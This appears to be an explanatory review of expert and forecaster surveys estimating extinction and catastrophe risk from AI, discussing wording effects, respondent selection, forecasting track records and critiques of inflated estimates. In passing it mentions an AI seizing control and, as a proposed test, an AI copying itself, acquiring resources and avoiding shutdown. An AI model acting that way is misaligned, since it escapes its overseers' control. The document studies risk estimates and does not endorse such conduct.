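The most recent large panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), considered global catastrophe rather than extinction. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 for the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress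 is slow and AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

The experts also estimated the chance of an equally large catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress it was 15%, and the median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, which implies a total of roughly

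2% / 0.3 ≈ 6.7%

Subtracting the risk from AI leaves about 5 percentage points in both cases. Medians don't subtract exactly, but nearly all the extra risk from rapid progress seems to be attributed to AI. That attribution depends partly on labelling, since an AI-designed virus could count as an AI catastrophe or as a pandemic. Experts who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so entangled with other hazards that few catastrophes would not involve it.

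The largest recent survey combines extinction with another outcome in one question. AI Impacts, a research group that first polled AI researchers in 2016, asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania stresses in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the researchers disagreed widely. A quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

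Some researchers at AI companies have given much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. LEAP's median expert gave 5% by 2050 for the loss of a tenth of humanity, even with rapid progress. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Comparing the two figures would require knowing how likely Williams thinks that condition is.

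### Estimates since 2008

Numerical rankings of extinction risks go back at least to July 2008, when researchers polled attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. Superintelligent AI and weapons built with molecular nanotechnology (machines that assemble things atom by atom) tied as the most likely causes, at 5% each.

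Ord published his own table in *The Precipice* in 2020. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. In 2023 AI Impacts carried out its biggest survey, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey.

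| Date | Respondents | Question | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | AI experts on the LEAP panel | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| February 2026 | 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in existential-risk work | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
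| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Late 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same, in several wordings | None, or 100 years | 37.8–51.4% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| 2023 | 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
| June–October 2022 | Domain experts in the tournament | Extinction, by hazard | 2100 | AI 3%, engineered pathogens 1%, nuclear war 0.55%, all causes 6% |
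| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction, by hazard | 2100 | AI 0.38%, nuclear war 0.074%, engineered pathogens 0.01%, all causes 1% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe, by hazard | 100 years | AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, all causes 1 in 6 |
| 2008 | Conference attendees in Oxford | Extinction, by hazard | 2100 | AI 5%, engineered pandemics 2%, nuclear war 1%, all causes 19% |

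AI ranks first or joint first in all four lists that compare hazards, but the size of its lead varies. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while both groups in the tournament put it at about five times.

Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. So the risk from AI could be anywhere from 3.3% to 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1.1% to 10%, which means pandemics could be the greater risk. The risk from nuclear war would be at most 0.3%, well below both ranges. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can know such risks even to within a factor of three.

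The same essay points out that Ord doesn't define the "unaligned AI" in his table. He mostly discusses an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. It is unclear which of these his 1 in 10 estimate includes. The AI Impacts question has the same limitation, since a sudden massacre and a gradual loss of power would both count. A high answer therefore does little to show whether AI is a slow driver or a one-time danger.

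### Extinction, lesser disasters and other species

When a survey question combines human extinction with permanent disempowerment, a respondent can give a high probability while thinking extinction unlikely. One respondent to the February 2026 survey put human extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and could not record the two estimates separately.

The tournament did ask separate questions about extinction and about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, and the ranking changed. Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance by 2100 and an AI catastrophe about 2.1%. For extinction they put AI well ahead. They evidently thought that an AI catastrophe, though less likely, would be far more likely to leave no survivors:

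AI: 0.38% / 2.13% ≈ 18%

Nuclear war: 0.074% / 4% ≈ 2%

The domain experts' medians give 25% for AI and about 7% for nuclear war. Applying the two AI ratios to LEAP's figures gives a very rough range for extinction from AI by 2100:

2% × 0.18 ≈ 0.4%

10% × 0.25 = 2.5%

These calculations combine answers from different groups and treat medians as if they came from one person, so they show only how far apart a catastrophe figure and an extinction figure can be.

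Some surveys count much smaller disasters as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 without extra efforts to prevent it. A catastrophic outcome meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A million people are about 0.01% of humanity, and a purely financial loss might kill nobody.

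It would also be a mistake to combine those 18 figures. If they were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

In GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against any such total because the categories overlap. For instance, a cyberattack by an AI with dangerous capabilities could belong to several.

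None of the questions in the table is about other species. The nearest equivalent is Forest Isbell and colleagues' 2022 survey of more than 3,000 biodiversity experts, whose median estimate was that about 30% of species had become threatened or extinct since 1500. This figure also combines two outcomes, and most threatened species are still alive. The survey covered causes such as land use, climate change and pollution, but not AI. So there is no expert ranking of AI as a cause of mass extinction, and a high estimate of human extinction risk is not a substitute for one.

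### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues gave different respondents different versions of their question. The median answer was 5% for a general version about AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and 10% for a narrower version about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. An outcome with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same outcome with any AI-related cause. No one contradicted themselves, since nobody answered both versions, but naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

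The largest known effect of question wording comes from members of the public. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses how hard it is to get people to state very small probabilities. When his institute asked for a percentage, people typically gave AI a few percent chance of causing extinction. When it showed others examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds, the typical answer was around 1 in 30 million. People who think in whole percentages can't easily express a probability between 0 and 1%. Wording may affect specialists less, but the gap is so large that even a much weaker effect would matter.

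Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed its questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group's lead researcher defends the survey, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. The survey worded its question about the risk in several ways, which is a point in its favour because readers can see how much the wording matters. Depending on the version, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Wording therefore can't explain away the concern, though it could easily double or halve a median.

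Reports on expert panels can also misstate what respondents meant. In LEAP's early rounds, respondents predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario for AI progress, and the institute presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that someone could be 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario without thinking the scenario had a 30% chance of happening. The institute later corrected the description.

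### Who answers

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Across the three versions of the risk question, 1,489 people answered and 51% of them gave at least 10%, which is about 760 researchers. If nobody else on the list agreed with them, their share would be

760 / 19,874 ≈ 4%

If everyone who didn't reply agreed, the figure would be about 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, and the organisers tried to limit bias by revealing little about the survey's content in their invitations. But the result still depends on those who replied being similar to those who didn't.

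The bias could go in either direction. Researchers worried about AI may be keener to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also attract people optimistic about what AI can achieve. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and those companies now publish less. Their views may well differ, since Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the companies.

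Selection is more obvious in smaller groups. The 59 people in the February 2026 survey gave a median of 25%, but they were attending a meeting about existential risk and agreed to share their answers. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk. It is sensible to count people who work on a danger as experts on it, but people who looked at the arguments and found them weak are likely to be working on something else, and so to be left out.

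Researchers can consider a risk substantial without considering it the main problem. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their chief concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, while 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

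### Why the tournament's two groups disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a forecasting exercise that brought together experts on the hazards and superforecasters, who had a record of predicting world events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked with others from their own group, and finally joined mixed teams in which each side tried to persuade the other. After four months, participants' views on AI had barely changed.

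The organisers could pay participants for accurate answers to short-term questions, but they couldn't pay anyone after human extinction. For distant questions, they instead rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. In both groups, people who made these predictions more accurately tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. That suggests the most worried participants were less aware of how others thought, but it doesn't show that the others were right.

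One possible explanation was that the superforecasters had not spent long enough on the arguments about AI. In 2023 the institute tested this by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for weeks of reading and discussion. At the end, the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

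The groups agreed about more than those figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about what would happen this century once AI that surpassed people existed. The sceptics expected change to be slower and thought a prediction as unusual as extinction needed strong evidence. The concerned group thought creating something more capable than people was dangerous by default.

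The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point. If that is right, most of the disagreement will remain even if good evidence arrives over the next few years.

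### The missing track record

Nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions, and no one could easily acquire one. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance this century and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

A hundred years of survival would therefore barely distinguish between them.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and superforecasters did worse on them than experts. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a date that has since passed. AI reached it in July 2025. Across the AI advances that did happen, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the superforecasters' average forecast as 9.7%, compared with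 24.6% for the experts. Counting only events that happened favours high forecasts, since answering 100% to everything would earn a perfect score. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most over the past 18 months, while experts did better and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

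Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress may still be right about extinction, especially as the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected extremely capable AI this century. But they have a reason to raise their estimates, because LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate assumed slow progress, multiplying it by five would give 1.9%, still below the experts' 3%.

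Agreement between forecasts can also be misleading. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the human researchers who answered this version in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0 to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other text in their training data, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned sources such as surveys or experts. People read the same polls, so a figure of 10% can become more familiar and seem better established without any new evidence.

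### The case that the estimates are inflated

Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, partly agrees. He calls a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their*, 2026).

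A probability estimate made without data can still be useful, because people can state their beliefs more precisely with a number than with a word like "possible". But the estimate is no more credible than the reasoning behind it. This applies to low estimates too, since 0.1% is also a judgement about an event that has never happened.

Thorstad, who doubts that the risk will fall after this century, argues in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks* that leading estimates are already too high. Climate change is one of his main examples, because scientists know enough about it to check the claims. John Halstead, who wrote a long review of the subject, struggled to get his estimate of the direct risk of extinction from climate change above 1 in 100,000. Ord puts the risk of any existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, and the difference in definitions alone can hardly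 explain a hundredfold gap. Thorstad suspects that estimates for AI and engineered pandemics stay high partly because they are harder to check.

There is a statistical reason to share some of that suspicion. Suppose ten hazards each have a true risk of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to come out at 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The chance that at least one hazard appears to have a 1% risk is

1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 98%

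Whichever hazard tops the list will then almost certainly look ten times as dangerous as it is. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it is strongest where estimates are least certain, as they are for AI. The remedy is to move uncertain estimates towards a more typical value, but people disagree about what is typical for a technology with no precedent. The resulting estimate will be tiny if they start from the natural extinction rate, but may not be if they start from the premise that AI will surpass humanity.

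### The field's values and its attention

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue more broadly in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group shaped the study of existential risk around its own values, including the hope that advanced technology will give humanity an enormous future. By Bostrom's definition, merely failing to reach such a future can be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what could kill everyone separately from which futures are worth having. They also want more attention to vulnerability, and a wider range of people to help decide which risks are acceptable.

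Where a belief comes from can't show that it is false, and a more diverse group might also conclude that AI is dangerous. But the objection is stronger here than it would be in a field with good data, where measurements can correct researchers' shared assumptions. Estimates of extinction risk from AI rest almost entirely on judgement, so those assumptions can affect the estimates without being corrected.

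The 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues supports part of this account, though it is not an independent check because Kemp co-wrote it. The team searched a large catalogue of research for the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", found 3,437 documents, grouped them by how many references they shared, and kept 1,105 for analysis. AI was the most common subject, with climate change close behind. Most of the research came from the United States and Britain, and a small set of authors wrote many of the articles. Several early researchers, including Bostrom, had ties to transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to enhance human beings.

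The field's foundational works share many references with the papers on AI, probably because many early scholars were particularly interested in AI. Later researchers who cite those works for their definitions therefore find AI presented as a leading example. AI's prominence could reflect the founders' good judgement or a habit the field inherited from them.

The number of papers on a hazard is a poor measure of its danger. In 2020, publications on pandemics rose while those on every other topic fell or stayed level, probably because Covid-19 drew researchers away from other work. The long-term risk of extinction from nuclear war or AI did not fall that year. The number of papers also depends on funding, and scientists may publish more on a question because it is unresolved.

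Nuclear war doesn't form a separate group in the review, although scientists have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. This may be partly because the search could find only documents that used one of the field's two terms, and a climate scientist can publish a model of nuclear winter without using either.
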